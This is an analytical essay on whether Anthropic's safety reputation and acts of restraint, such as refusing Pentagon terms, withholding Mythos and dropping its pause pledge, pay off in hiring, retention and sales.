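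Suppose OpenAI has 2,000 engineers and Anthropic has 500. If 80 move from OpenAI to Anthropic and 10 move the other way, the ratio is 8 to 1. But that is 4% of OpenAI's engineers and 2% of Anthropic's, so an engineer at OpenAI was only twice as likely to switch. If the companies had been equally attractive and 2% of each had switched, the ratio would still have been 4 to 1.

The number of job openings also matters. If OpenAI had 1,000 jobs to fill that year and Anthropic had 500, the expected ratio between equally attractive companies would be only 2 to 1, and the actual 8 to 1 would mean that engineers preferred Anthropic by a factor of 4. With these invented numbers, the same 8 to 1 ratio is consistent with a preference factor of either 2 or 4, depending on whether people move when they are unhappy or when a job is available.

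A later report, SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), compares how many engineers each company hired for every one it lost. It puts the ratio between 2 and 3 for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Tech Today's *SignalFire* gives exact ratios of 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google.

Such a ratio depends mostly on growth. If a company's staff grows by a fraction $g$ in a year and it hires $r$ people for each one it loses, then its departures as a share of its starting staff are

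$$d = \frac{g}{r-1}.$$

A company's ratio of hires to departures depends on how fast it is growing as well as how well it keeps people. A company that doubles in size while hiring 22 people for each one it loses has lost about 5% of its starting staff, the same share as a company that grows by 10% while hiring only 3 for each one it loses.

The formula also casts some doubt on SignalFire's figures. A retention rate of 80% over two years means losing about 11% a year. A company that loses 11% of its engineers a year and hires 2.68 for each one lost grows by about 18% a year, but Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold in the 21 months after 2024. The figures cover different periods, and engineers may differ from other staff, but the mismatch is large enough to suggest that the profiles missed many recent hires or that the two reports counted people differently.

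SignalFire left AI companies out of its comparison of long-term retention because they had too little history. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cited the AI companies' short history and small headcounts as reasons for ranking Meta first.

More recent figures from Zeki, a company that tracks technical talent, are better for Anthropic. They cover research and advanced engineering staff, the group that matters most here. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic gained 22 such employees for each one it lost in 2025, against 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic's research staff grew as fast as the company overall, its research departures in 2025 equaled about 8% of the research staff it had at the start of the year. That figure is low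 but quite uncertain, because Anthropic's ratio in these data is eight times the one from SignalFire.

### What the extra stayers are worth

Taken at face value, SignalFire's retention rates mean that 800 of every 1,000 people Anthropic hires are still there after two years, 130 more than at OpenAI and 20 more than at DeepMind. The saving depends on the cost of replacing someone, including the recruiter's time, the new hire's signing award and the months before that person is fully productive. The table assumes that each replacement costs either \$500,000 or \$2 million.

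| Compared with | Extra stayers per 1,000 hires | Saving at \$500,000 each | Saving at \$2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 130 | \$65 million | \$260 million |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | \$10 million | \$40 million |

Anthropic has added at least 4,360 people since the end of 2024. If they stay at the same rates and replacing each would cost \$500,000, the company's retention advantage over OpenAI is worth about \$283 million over two years, or about a day and a half of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At \$2 million each, the advantage would be worth about six days' revenue. Both estimates surely overstate the value of Anthropic's safety reputation, because they attribute the whole difference in retention to it.

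The loss of one exceptional researcher could cost far more than \$2 million if it delayed a new model. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's revenue per employee over the previous year at \$6.6 million, up from \$1.4 million a year earlier. This average suggests that a few lost months of work can be expensive, though it doesn't measure what Anthropic loses when somebody leaves, since customers keep using Claude.

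Lower pay could save much more than better retention, because it would apply to everyone. IBTimes UK reports that at the end of June 2026, Anthropic had yet to record \$23.7 billion of expense for shares it had promised staff on certain conditions. That is about \$4.5 million for each of 5,300 employees, on top of salaries and stock options. If Anthropic would have had to promise 5% more without its safety reputation, the reputation saved its shareholders about \$1.2 billion. No published figure shows whether it would have had to. One could test this with Stern's method, by comparing what Anthropic and its rivals offered the same researchers, including the expected value of the shares, and which offers the researchers accepted.

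### Other reasons to stay

SignalFire itself attributes Anthropic's success to autonomy for researchers, flexible work, tolerance of unconventional thinkers and career paths that don't force people into management. It also says that many developers like Claude and that engineers often want to work on products they use themselves, but it doesn't mention safety.

Some of this is ordinary good management, which a company could practise while being reckless with its models. Safety could still explain part of it, since some researchers may see autonomy as the freedom to study how models go wrong. According to Nolan, the commitment to safety appears to have attracted some leading engineers, such as Jan Leike, who joined from OpenAI in 2024 after complaining that it put "shiny products" ahead of safety.

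Anthropic's youth is another explanation. SignalFire calls it "the hot new startup" and describes DeepMind's larger, longer-serving staff as "ripe for movement". People who have spent eight years with one employer may be bored, and a new company offers them more responsibility. This helps explain why people move to Anthropic, but not why they stay longer than people do at OpenAI, where much of the staff was also fairly new.

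Researchers also join to work with colleagues they admire. Suppose safety attracted Anthropic's first 50 researchers, and the next 500 came mainly because of those 50. In a survey, most staff would say they came for their colleagues, yet few of them would have come without the safety reputation. An early reputation can therefore keep making it easier to hire people who don't care about safety. The sceptic can reply that this benefit comes from founding the company as the safe alternative to OpenAI, and that the colleagues might well stay if Anthropic withheld fewer models.

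Equity may be the strongest reason. At the end of June 2026, options held by employees and others were worth \$98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, according to IBTimes UK. The average exercise price was \$2.89 a share, and the prospectus assumed a listing price of \$74, Mint reports. At those prices, someone with 100,000 options would gain about \$7.1 million. About \$48 billion of the \$98.2 billion was in options that holders could not yet exercise, which people usually lose if they leave.

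A retention rate for 2026 would therefore be very weak evidence about whether safety keeps researchers from leaving, because someone who dislikes the company's conduct or is tired of the work still has a strong reason to stay another year.

This is less of a problem for SignalFire's group, because Anthropic's shares were worth much less then. In 2025 the company offered to buy shares from current and former staff with at least two years' service, at a price that valued it at \$61.5 billion. Each could sell up to a fifth of their holdings, for at most \$2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Most of the people SignalFire counted had already served two years when Anthropic made the offer, so it could have given them a reason to stay that long only if they had expected something like it. They probably did expect their shares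 to become valuable if the company succeeded, as employees of most start-ups hope.

### Meta's offers and Anthropic's refusal to match them

In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was trying to recruit rivals' staff for a new group called Superintelligence Labs. According to Jackson, some companies were offering packages worth more than a billion dollars. Dario Amodei said on the *Big Technology Podcast* that Anthropic would not match such offers individually. He thought it unfair for someone to earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg had thrown a dart at a board and hit that person's name.

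Amodei said that several employees turned Meta down and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". In his view, Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which isn't for sale. At least two engineers reportedly did go to Meta. The episode looks like good evidence of a compensating differential, since people stayed despite being offered a great deal of money to leave.

It is hard to tell how much they gave up, because neither Meta's offers nor the employees' existing holdings are public. Anthropic's value rose about 28-fold, from \$61.5 billion in March 2025 to \$1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026. Each share has risen by less than that because new investors have diluted earlier shareholders, but an employee with a few million dollars of equity in 2025 may well have done better by staying than by accepting Meta's offer. Nobody could have counted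 on this growth when the offers came, but an employee who expected only a fraction of it had a financial reason to refuse.

OpenAI's experience also makes the mission a less convincing explanation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that a "few great people" had joined Meta but said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers. He and Amodei both had an interest in making such claims. If they were right, Meta had trouble hiring from companies with quite different safety reputations, and the reason might be Meta itself. Jackson mentions Meta's disappointing models and privacy violations, and reports that only 3 of the 14 people who wrote its 2023 paper on the Llama model still worked there.

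Anthropic would have had a reason to refuse to match Meta's offers even if it didn't care about fairness. Suppose that Meta offers one engineer \$5 million a year more, and that 40 colleagues are equally skilled. If Anthropic matches the offer and the colleagues find out, it may have to give all 41 the same raise, at a cost of \$205 million a year. Losing the engineer would cost much less. A rule against individual matching also gives employees less reason to collect outside offers. The refusal is therefore consistent with both sincere beliefs about fairness and ordinary cost control, and Anthropic could keep refusing because few people left.

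In January 2026 SignalFire estimated that 95% of candidates who receive a job offer from Anthropic accept it. The figure suggests that few candidates turned down Anthropic's offers for higher-paying ones, but it doesn't include people who lost interest during the interviews. A company can also raise its acceptance rate by asking candidates whether they would accept before it makes a formal offer.

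### What employees can see

Employees see much more of a company's conduct than customers do. They may know whether managers shortened a safety test to meet a deadline, or released a model despite objections from the people who examined it. If mission-driven researchers leave when they discover such carelessness, a firm that is insincere about safety will struggle to keep the hiring benefit.

That would weaken the fourth step of the sceptical argument, which assumes that restraint is as profitable for an insincere firm as for a sincere one. In the earlier model, too, both kinds of firm saved the same amount on hiring once they showed restraint.

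Suppose two AI firms each hire 1,000 people, and 300 at each firm accept \$100,000 a year less because they believe their employer cares about safety. One firm does care, and it saves \$30 million a year, or \$60 million over two years. The other withholds a model to look careful but cuts corners on safety in private, and its staff find out after a year. Half of the 300 then leave, and replacing them costs \$500,000 each. The rest demand full pay. This firm saves \$30 million in the first year and loses \$75 million in the second, so it ends up \$45 million worse off.

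Suppose that withholding the model costs each firm \$100 million and earns it \$50 million from customers. The total return is \$110 million for the sincere firm and \$5 million for the insincere one. Only the sincere firm profits from restraint, so restraint can pay for itself and still reveal the firm's motive. This is a form of Spence's condition, because the same act has a lower net cost for the kind of firm that outsiders are looking for.

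But the insincere firm could be careful in private too. If it expects cutting corners to drive away valuable staff, it may run every test properly for purely commercial reasons, and they will have nothing to discover. Staff can observe its conduct more closely than outsiders can, but they can't observe its motives directly. They do see decisions that no customer will ever hear about, and meetings in which someone argues for safety when it clearly won't be profitable. An insincere firm would have to keep up the pretence then too, which is harder than withholding one famous model.

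The experiments suggest that an insincere firm could at least attract applicants. In Burbano's experiment on Elance, freelancers submitted lower bids to a start-up that merely described its good intentions, which they had little chance to check. Researchers choosing between AI companies can ask friends who work there, but they still depend heavily on reputation until they start. So if employees detect insincerity, it should affect retention more than applications. Anthropic's high retention among people who joined before 2023 is consistent with their having liked what they saw, though DeepMind's was almost as high.

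Anthropic's employees are not neutral judges of its conduct, either. Many joined because they believed in the company, and someone who changed jobs for a mission may be slow to admit a mistake. In a company of 5,300 people, most also know little about decisions outside their own team. They also own shares, so they gain when the company puts profit first. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to hold Anthropic to its public purpose. That could help safety if they care about it more than the trustees do, or harm it if they care more about the share price.

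For the same reason, a departure reveals more than a decision to stay. An employee who gives up valuable options to resign over safety sends a costly signal, whereas one who stays may be waiting for the money. The stock-market listing will make staying somewhat more informative. IBTimes UK reports that eligible staff could transfer up to 10% of the shares covered by the restrictions from the first day of trading, and may transfer a further 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. Employees who have sold enough shares that they no longer need a salary will have less financial reason to stay if the company's conduct troubles them.

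## What Anthropic's acts of restraint cost and earned

Anthropic's best-known acts of restraint are five decisions it made between 2022 and April 2026. Its executives have publicly estimated the financial cost of two of them.

| Decision | Revenue forgone | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back the first Claude, 2022 | No public estimate | |
| Cutting off Chinese-owned companies, September 2025 | Several hundred million dollars | Dario Amodei |
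| Keeping Claude free of advertising, February 2026 | No public estimate | |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Up to \$200 million over two years from the contract; "multiple billions" in 2026 if other customers left too | The contract's ceiling; Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer |
| Limiting the release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No public estimate | |

These sums are only a starting point, because they don't show what management expected when it decided.

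### The first Claude

Anthropic had a working Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it to the public until March 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous.

The delay could have cost Anthropic anywhere from a few million dollars to several billion, depending on what made Claude grow. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at \$100 million in 2023 and \$1 billion in 2024. If revenue was growing tenfold a year and the delay moved the whole curve back by six months, revenue at every later date was $10^{-1/2}$, or about 32%, of what it would have been. Anthropic would then have earned about \$3.2 billion in 2024 without the delay. If growth instead depended on Claude's skill at coding, which came later, an earlier launch would have added only half a year of sales when they were at their lowest. The smaller figure is probably closer to the truth, since revenue took off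 only once Claude was good at writing code, although a head start with the public might also have been worth a lot.

Anthropic could hardly have foreseen the larger loss, since ChatGPT's popularity surprised even OpenAI, which had launched it as a research preview. By Dario Amodei's account, Anthropic's founders didn't know how they would make money, so they probably expected delaying the model's release to cost little and earn nothing. A start-up that cared only about profit would still have had more reason to release the model than to wait, because it had investors to impress and no established business to protect. (Google, which had such a business, kept its chatbot LaMDA from general release in the same period.) The delay is therefore some evidence of sincerity, but it shows only that the founders were willing to give up what looked like a small amount.

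### Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic didn't sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies could still buy it through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic began refusing to serve any company whose majority owners are from China or other countries where it doesn't sell. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would reduce the company's revenue by an amount in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In February 2026 Amodei spoke of several hundred million while defending Anthropic's record on national security against the Pentagon. The two may have meant the same sum, but Amodei had a reason to make it sound large. It isn't clear whether either figure covers a single year.

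Losing \$300 million a year would have mattered more to Anthropic in 2025 than it would now. Its annualized revenue was \$3 billion at the end of May 2025 and \$9 billion at the end of the year, so the loss was between about 3% and 10% of that revenue. Anthropic also still relied on investors' money. In June 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor site's reconstruction of the finances, reported that the company was projecting its first operating profit for the second quarter of that year.

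The cut-off probably gave few customers a reason to buy more Claude. An American bank, for example, has little reason to care whether a Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore can use the same model. The policy might have won goodwill in Washington, but five months later the government declared Anthropic a security risk.

A profit-seeking company had one good reason to turn some of these customers away. Several Chinese technology groups build models that compete with Claude, and Anthropic complained that such companies could train those models on Claude's answers. Selling to them might have cost more in the long run than it brought in. This explains barring a rival AI developer but not the games studio. The cut-off is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's leaders cared about something besides profit if most of the lost revenue came from companies that don't build models, but weak evidence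 if most of it came from rivals. Anthropic hasn't said how the revenue was divided.

### What \$300 million has to earn back

Three hundred million dollars is about 1.8% of the \$16.3 billion that Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026. If the cut-off raised sales to everyone else by that much, Anthropic recovered the revenue it had given up. (If the \$300 million is a yearly figure, only half of it belongs in a half-year comparison, and the threshold is 0.9%.)

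Companies care about profit, though, and the lost sales may have been more profitable than the ones that replaced them. Let $F$ be the revenue forgone and $m_F$ the share of it that would have been profit. Let $E$ be the extra revenue that restraint brings in and $m_E$ the share of that which is profit. The company breaks even when $m_E E = m_F F$, or

$$E = F \times \frac{m_F}{m_E}.$$

With $F$ at \$300 million:

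| Profit on each forgone dollar | Profit on each extra dollar | Extra revenue needed | Share of first-half revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cents | 15 cents | \$300 million | 1.8% |
| 100 cents | 50 cents | \$600 million | 3.7% |
| 50 cents | 15 cents | \$1 billion | 6.1% |
| 100 cents | 15 cents | \$2 billion | 12.3% |

If the lost sales and the new ones are equally profitable, the margins cancel and the threshold stays at 1.8%. It rises to 12.3% if the whole \$300 million would have been profit while new customers yield only 15 cents of profit on the dollar. That could happen if Anthropic had already paid for the computers the barred companies would have used, left them idle, and then had to rent expensive new ones for the customers it gained. The 15 cents comes from Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter, and the other margins are invented.

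Anthropic's computers were probably not idle. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic’s CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company*, reports Rao saying that a company that buys too little computing power risks being unable to serve its customers. If other buyers were already waiting, Anthropic could sell them the capacity it had refused to Chinese-owned companies. The real loss and the threshold would then both be close to zero.

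The sales evidence is consistent with Anthropic's whole safety reputation explaining 2% of its revenue or 10%. Depending on margins, the share of revenue needed for the sacrifice to pay for itself could be 1.8%, which is below both figures, or 12.3%, which is above both. Even 1.8% is a lot to expect from one decision that most customers have probably forgotten, if they ever heard of it.

The sacrifice may also have grown since 2025. If the barred companies' spending had grown ninefold, as that of Anthropic's other customers did in the year to autumn 2026, \$300 million a year would have become \$2.7 billion, about 4% of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Management couldn't have counted on growth like that, so the larger figure is better evidence of what the decision cost than of why Anthropic made it.

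### Claude without advertisements

In early 2026, as OpenAI prepared to show advertisements in ChatGPT, Anthropic promised that Claude would have none. It advertised the promise during the Super Bowl, about the most expensive airtime on American television. Daniela Amodei later gave an ethical reason for the decision. In a Stanford talk reported by The Stanford Daily, she said people tell AI tools much more personal things than they would post on Instagram.

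The revenue Anthropic forgoes by not showing advertisements depends on how many people use Claude for free and what advertisers would pay to reach them. If there were 50 million free users (an invented number) and each brought in \$5 a year, advertisements would earn \$250 million a year. But some free users later ask for Claude at work. If advertisements annoyed enough people to reduce total revenue by 1%, Anthropic would lose about \$680 million a year at the third quarter's revenue rate.

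Advertising suits a business with a huge free audience, which OpenAI had and Anthropic didn't. Promising not to carry ads therefore cost Anthropic little and gave it a selling point against a rival, so a company that cared only about profit could easily have made the same promise. The promise would be better evidence of sincerity if Anthropic kept it after gaining an audience as large as ChatGPT's.

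### The Pentagon contract

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to \$200 million. That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These details come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of two lawsuits Anthropic brought over what followed.

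The contract was small compared with the rest of Anthropic's business. Its ceiling works out at \$100 million a year, or 0.7% of the company's \$14 billion run rate in February 2026. All government agencies together account for less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, which reports on the prospectus. A company that wasn't especially principled could give up that much to please its staff and other customers.

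By the time Anthropic refused, it stood to lose much more than the contract. On 24 February the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

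### Customers who might follow the government

In March Anthropic's executives told a federal court how much they expected to lose, and The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists their estimates. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, expected to lose more than \$150 million in annual recurring revenue immediately from existing and expected military contracts. He had expected the whole public-sector business to bring in more than half a billion dollars in 2026, but said it might "disappear altogether" if defence contractors cut ties. Rao thought the damage across all customers could reach multiple billions of dollars that year, after allowing for how broadly each customer was likely to interpret the ban.

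Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, said one partner had replaced Claude with a rival model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, costing Anthropic an expected \$100 million or more in future revenue. He said negotiations with financial institutions over contracts worth about \$180 million had been disrupted, another customer had paused a \$15 million contract, and a financial technology company had halved one worth \$10 million. More than 100 enterprise customers had asked what dealing with Anthropic might mean for them. The deals total roughly \$300 million, and Anthropic may have recovered some of them later.

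The executives wanted a judge to block the designation, so they had reason to emphasize the harm. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper report from November, points out that the billions are Anthropic's own estimate, not damages set by a court. But the judge in California listed it as an undisputed fact that the government's measures "threaten to cripple Anthropic".

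By October Anthropic was giving investors a vaguer warning. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company thinks the dispute might do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay buying, decide not to buy or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

On 27 August the California court ruled that one designation was illegal retaliation against a critic of the government. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion from military contracts, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. That ruling concerned a second designation, made under a different law. Government contractors that rely on Claude are therefore still exposed to legal risk and disruption, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply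 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the court on 18 November to deny the request. The panel had split two to one. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic's refusal could still cost it much more or much less than it has so far.

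### Downloads and growth after the refusal

The dispute made Claude popular with the public. On 28 February Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, ahead of ChatGPT, according to the journalist Barbara Booth. Free downloads earn nothing unless they lead to paid use. As an invented example, if 5 million people downloaded Claude because of the dispute and 4% of them paid \$20 a month for a year, Anthropic would earn \$48 million, about half the yearly ceiling of the Pentagon contract. Subscriptions on that scale could have replaced a good part of the contract, but they would have made little difference to a loss of billions.

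Business revenue also grew very fast. Rao said in an interview that the run rate rose from \$9 billion to more than \$30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Growth sped up around the time of the refusal. The run rate rose by about 55%, to \$14 billion, in the six weeks to mid-February, then more than doubled in roughly the next seven weeks. At the earlier pace it would have reached only about \$23 billion by the end of March. The other \$7 billion is consistent with the view that restraint is profitable, but the timing alone doesn't show that the refusal caused it.

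There are too many other explanations for that. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026) reports that Anthropic already had surging sales, several viral products and a large funding round before the government acted. The company had released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, in early February, and programmers were rapidly adopting Claude Code. Two periods of a few weeks are also a poor basis for measuring a trend, because large contracts arrive irregularly. Rao recalled signing two commitments of at least \$10 million each during one Uber ride.

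Even with better data, nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have grown if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Its run rate was \$30 billion by the end of March. If it would otherwise have been \$33 billion, the refusal cost it \$3 billion in yearly revenue, even though revenue more than tripled that quarter. If it would have been \$28 billion, the refusal earned it \$2 billion. Anthropic's growth therefore doesn't refute Rao's prediction of lost billions, since the company might have grown even faster without the ban.

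### Would a company interested only in profit have refused?

It probably would have signed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic couldn't enforce its limits technically and had no direct view of what the military did with Claude. Accepting the new terms would therefore have meant little more than changing a contract. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. They didn't have Anthropic's reputation to protect, but their behaviour suggests that the ordinary commercial response was to agree.

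Staff costs are the best commercial argument for refusing. Anthropic had yet to record \$23.7 billion for shares promised to employees. If dropping the limits had forced it to add even 1% to that sum, the extra \$237 million would have exceeded the value of the whole contract. To offset a loss of \$2 billion in revenue, half of it profit, refusing would have had to avoid an increase of about 4%. That is a large effect for one clause in one contract, but a manager who feared a wave of resignations might have believed it.

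A profit-seeking company might also have refused as a bargaining tactic, hoping the Pentagon would compromise. The Pentagon did keep negotiating after it announced the ban, and wrote that the two sides were "very close". But Anthropic kept its limits after the designation took effect, and it was still fighting in court two months after losing in Washington. Keeping up a bluff for that long would have been a considerable risk.

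Amodei's emails to the department provide some evidence from the time of the decision. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. These offers suggest he was ready to lose the contract, and perhaps that he hoped to lose nothing else. The emails don't rule out a commercial motive, because a negotiator wouldn't tell the other side that refusing its terms might be good for sales.

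This is the hardest of the five decisions to explain by profit, because Hegseth had threatened a loss much larger than the contract before Amodei refused, and the return from refusing was very uncertain.

### Mythos and the cost of waiting

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. On 2 June it announced that it would add about 150 more, in fields such as power, water and health care (Askayo, 2026, *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*). A week later it released Fable 5, the version with extra safeguards, to everyone. Most customers therefore waited about two months for most of what Mythos could do, and some security firms still lack the rest.

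If Mythos would have added 5% to revenue in those two months, the delay cost Anthropic about \$385 million at the second quarter's rate. The 5% is a guess and doesn't account for Anthropic's shortage of computing power. Anthropic would have had to run Mythos on machines already in use for other Claude models, so some of the new sales would have replaced sales of those models.

Delay also uses up a lead over competitors. Askayo reports that in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Counted from April, that is a lead of 8 to 14 months, and the two-month wait used up between a seventh and a quarter of it. New models earn most of Anthropic's money. If a model sells well for six months and its successor still arrives on schedule, a two-month delay removes a third of that period.

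Anthropic warns in its prospectus that waiting could also slow its gains in capability relative to competitors. Lost sales leave less money for computing power, and engineers learn less about a model's faults when fewer people use it. But a company can keep using a model that it doesn't sell. Nolan reports from the prospectus that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research. Withholding a model can therefore leave its maker with a research tool that competitors lack, so waiting could either weaken or strengthen Anthropic's relative position.

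Dubach thinks safety is now more of a constraint on Anthropic than a lasting advantage, and expects the company to lose ground to others with fewer scruples. He cites slower releases in some product lines and a smaller pool of customers it can serve. His examples are less convincing than his argument. Besides the Pentagon dispute, he discusses Amodei's article calling for tighter controls on chip exports to China and Amodei's quarrel with the head of Nvidia, neither of which involved withholding anything from a customer. He also put Anthropic's annualized revenue at roughly \$10 billion in May 2026, when it was already more than three times that, so the constraint had done less damage by then than his figure implies.

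A company that cared only about profit could well have limited Mythos too. Customers would be slow to forgive a supplier whose product had helped someone break into their systems, and the lawsuits could be ruinous. Nolan reports that Anthropic doubts whether any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophe caused by AI. If an immediate release carried a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost Anthropic \$50 billion, the expected loss was \$500 million, more than the \$385 million in sales. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is also a memorable way to advertise how capable it is. The delay protected the public, but a short delay with these advantages is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive. Waiting two years while rivals sold similar models would be much stronger evidence.

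### Losses that the government imposed

The export restrictions that the US Department of Commerce imposed in June 2026 covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, and customers lost both models until the department lifted them, according to Mint. This may have been expensive. Anthropic was earning about \$127 million a day that quarter. If a quarter of that depended on the two models, and half of those customers stopped buying when they couldn't switch to an older Claude without trouble, each day cost about \$16 million. (The two fractions are invented.)

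Whatever the sum, it isn't a cost of restraint, because an insincere firm would have had to obey the same order.

The Pentagon's designation is harder to classify because the government imposed it, but in response to Anthropic's choice. Hegseth had announced the threat beforehand, so management must have weighed it, and some of the loss counts as a cost of refusing. How much depends on how seriously management took him. If Amodei thought there was a one in four chance of losing \$3 billion in sales, the refusal had an expected cost of \$750 million on top of the contract. If he thought the threat was empty, he expected to lose little more than the contract, and the billions that Rao later described were a surprise. Hegseth had also threatened to do almost the opposite, by declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without limits, so Amodei may well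 have doubted that he meant either threat.

The June order may affect how outsiders should interpret later release delays. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune (2026) that he expected the government to intervene again within weeks. He said OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions to a similar order. A company with that fear has a commercial reason to hold back a powerful model until officials are comfortable with it, even if neither the company nor its customers care about safety.

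## What happens to sales and staff when the reputation is damaged

Anthropic's reputation for safety was damaged several times in 2026. If customers and recruits choose the company because it is careful about safety, we would expect some of them to have left or stayed away afterwards. Economists have modelled how the fear of such losses can make even an insincere firm keep its promises.

### Reputation as a bond

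Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a firm would keep a promise that no court will enforce. In their model, customers pay a firm they trust more than its product costs to supply, and they stop buying once they learn that it has cheated them. A firm that cheats gains once but loses that premium in every later year. The future premium therefore works like a deposit that the firm loses if it breaks its promise.

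Write $\pi$ for the yearly premium, $\delta$ for what a dollar next year is worth today, and $k$ for the chance that customers find out. An insincere firm keeps its promise if the gain $G$ from breaking it is smaller than the expected loss:

$$G < k \times \frac{\delta\pi}{1-\delta}.$$

If the premium is 10 a year and the discount factor $\delta$ is 0.9, the future premium is worth 90 today. If customers have a 30% chance of finding out, the expected loss is 27, and any gain above 27 will tempt the firm.

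This assumes that every customer who finds out will mind. If the promise matters only to customers who supply a fifth of the premium, the expected loss drops to 5.4. The bond therefore protects what customers can see and care about. Klein and Leffler had in mind buyers who suffer from a shoddy product themselves. But when an AI model breaks into a stranger's computers, the stranger may never have bought anything from its maker. The bond protects strangers only as far as customers are willing to punish the company on their behalf.

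### The pledge to pause

From September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause developing and releasing models if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, argue that the pledge raised the reputational stakes, because releasing a model without those safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. In Klein and Leffler's terms, Anthropic had put up its reputation as a bond.

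Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. The company explained that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to implement (Anthropic, 2026). It also argued that if it stopped alone, less responsible developers would take the lead. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

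Whether commercial interest alone would have made Anthropic keep the pledge when faced with a pause depends partly on how much revenue its reputation brought in. Its revenue run rate was \$14 billion that month. Suppose its reputation brought in 2% of that, or \$280 million a year, and that breaking the pledge would have lost all of it. With a $\delta$ of 0.9, the sales at stake were worth about \$2.5 billion. If a pause would have cost a fifth of a year's revenue, or \$2.8 billion, a company interested only in profit would have broken the pledge. If the reputation brought in 10% of revenue, the sales at stake were worth \$12.6 billion and the same company would have paused. (The calculation ignores growth and treats all sales as equally profitable.) The sales evidence is consistent with either percentage, so outsiders couldn't have known whether profit alone was enough reason for Anthropic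 to keep the pledge.

They would also have had trouble catching a breach. Anthropic itself judged whether a model had crossed a threshold, and Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a crossing. In biology, there was a lot of room for judgement. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that it was high either. A footnote in the old policy also let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors weren't matching them.

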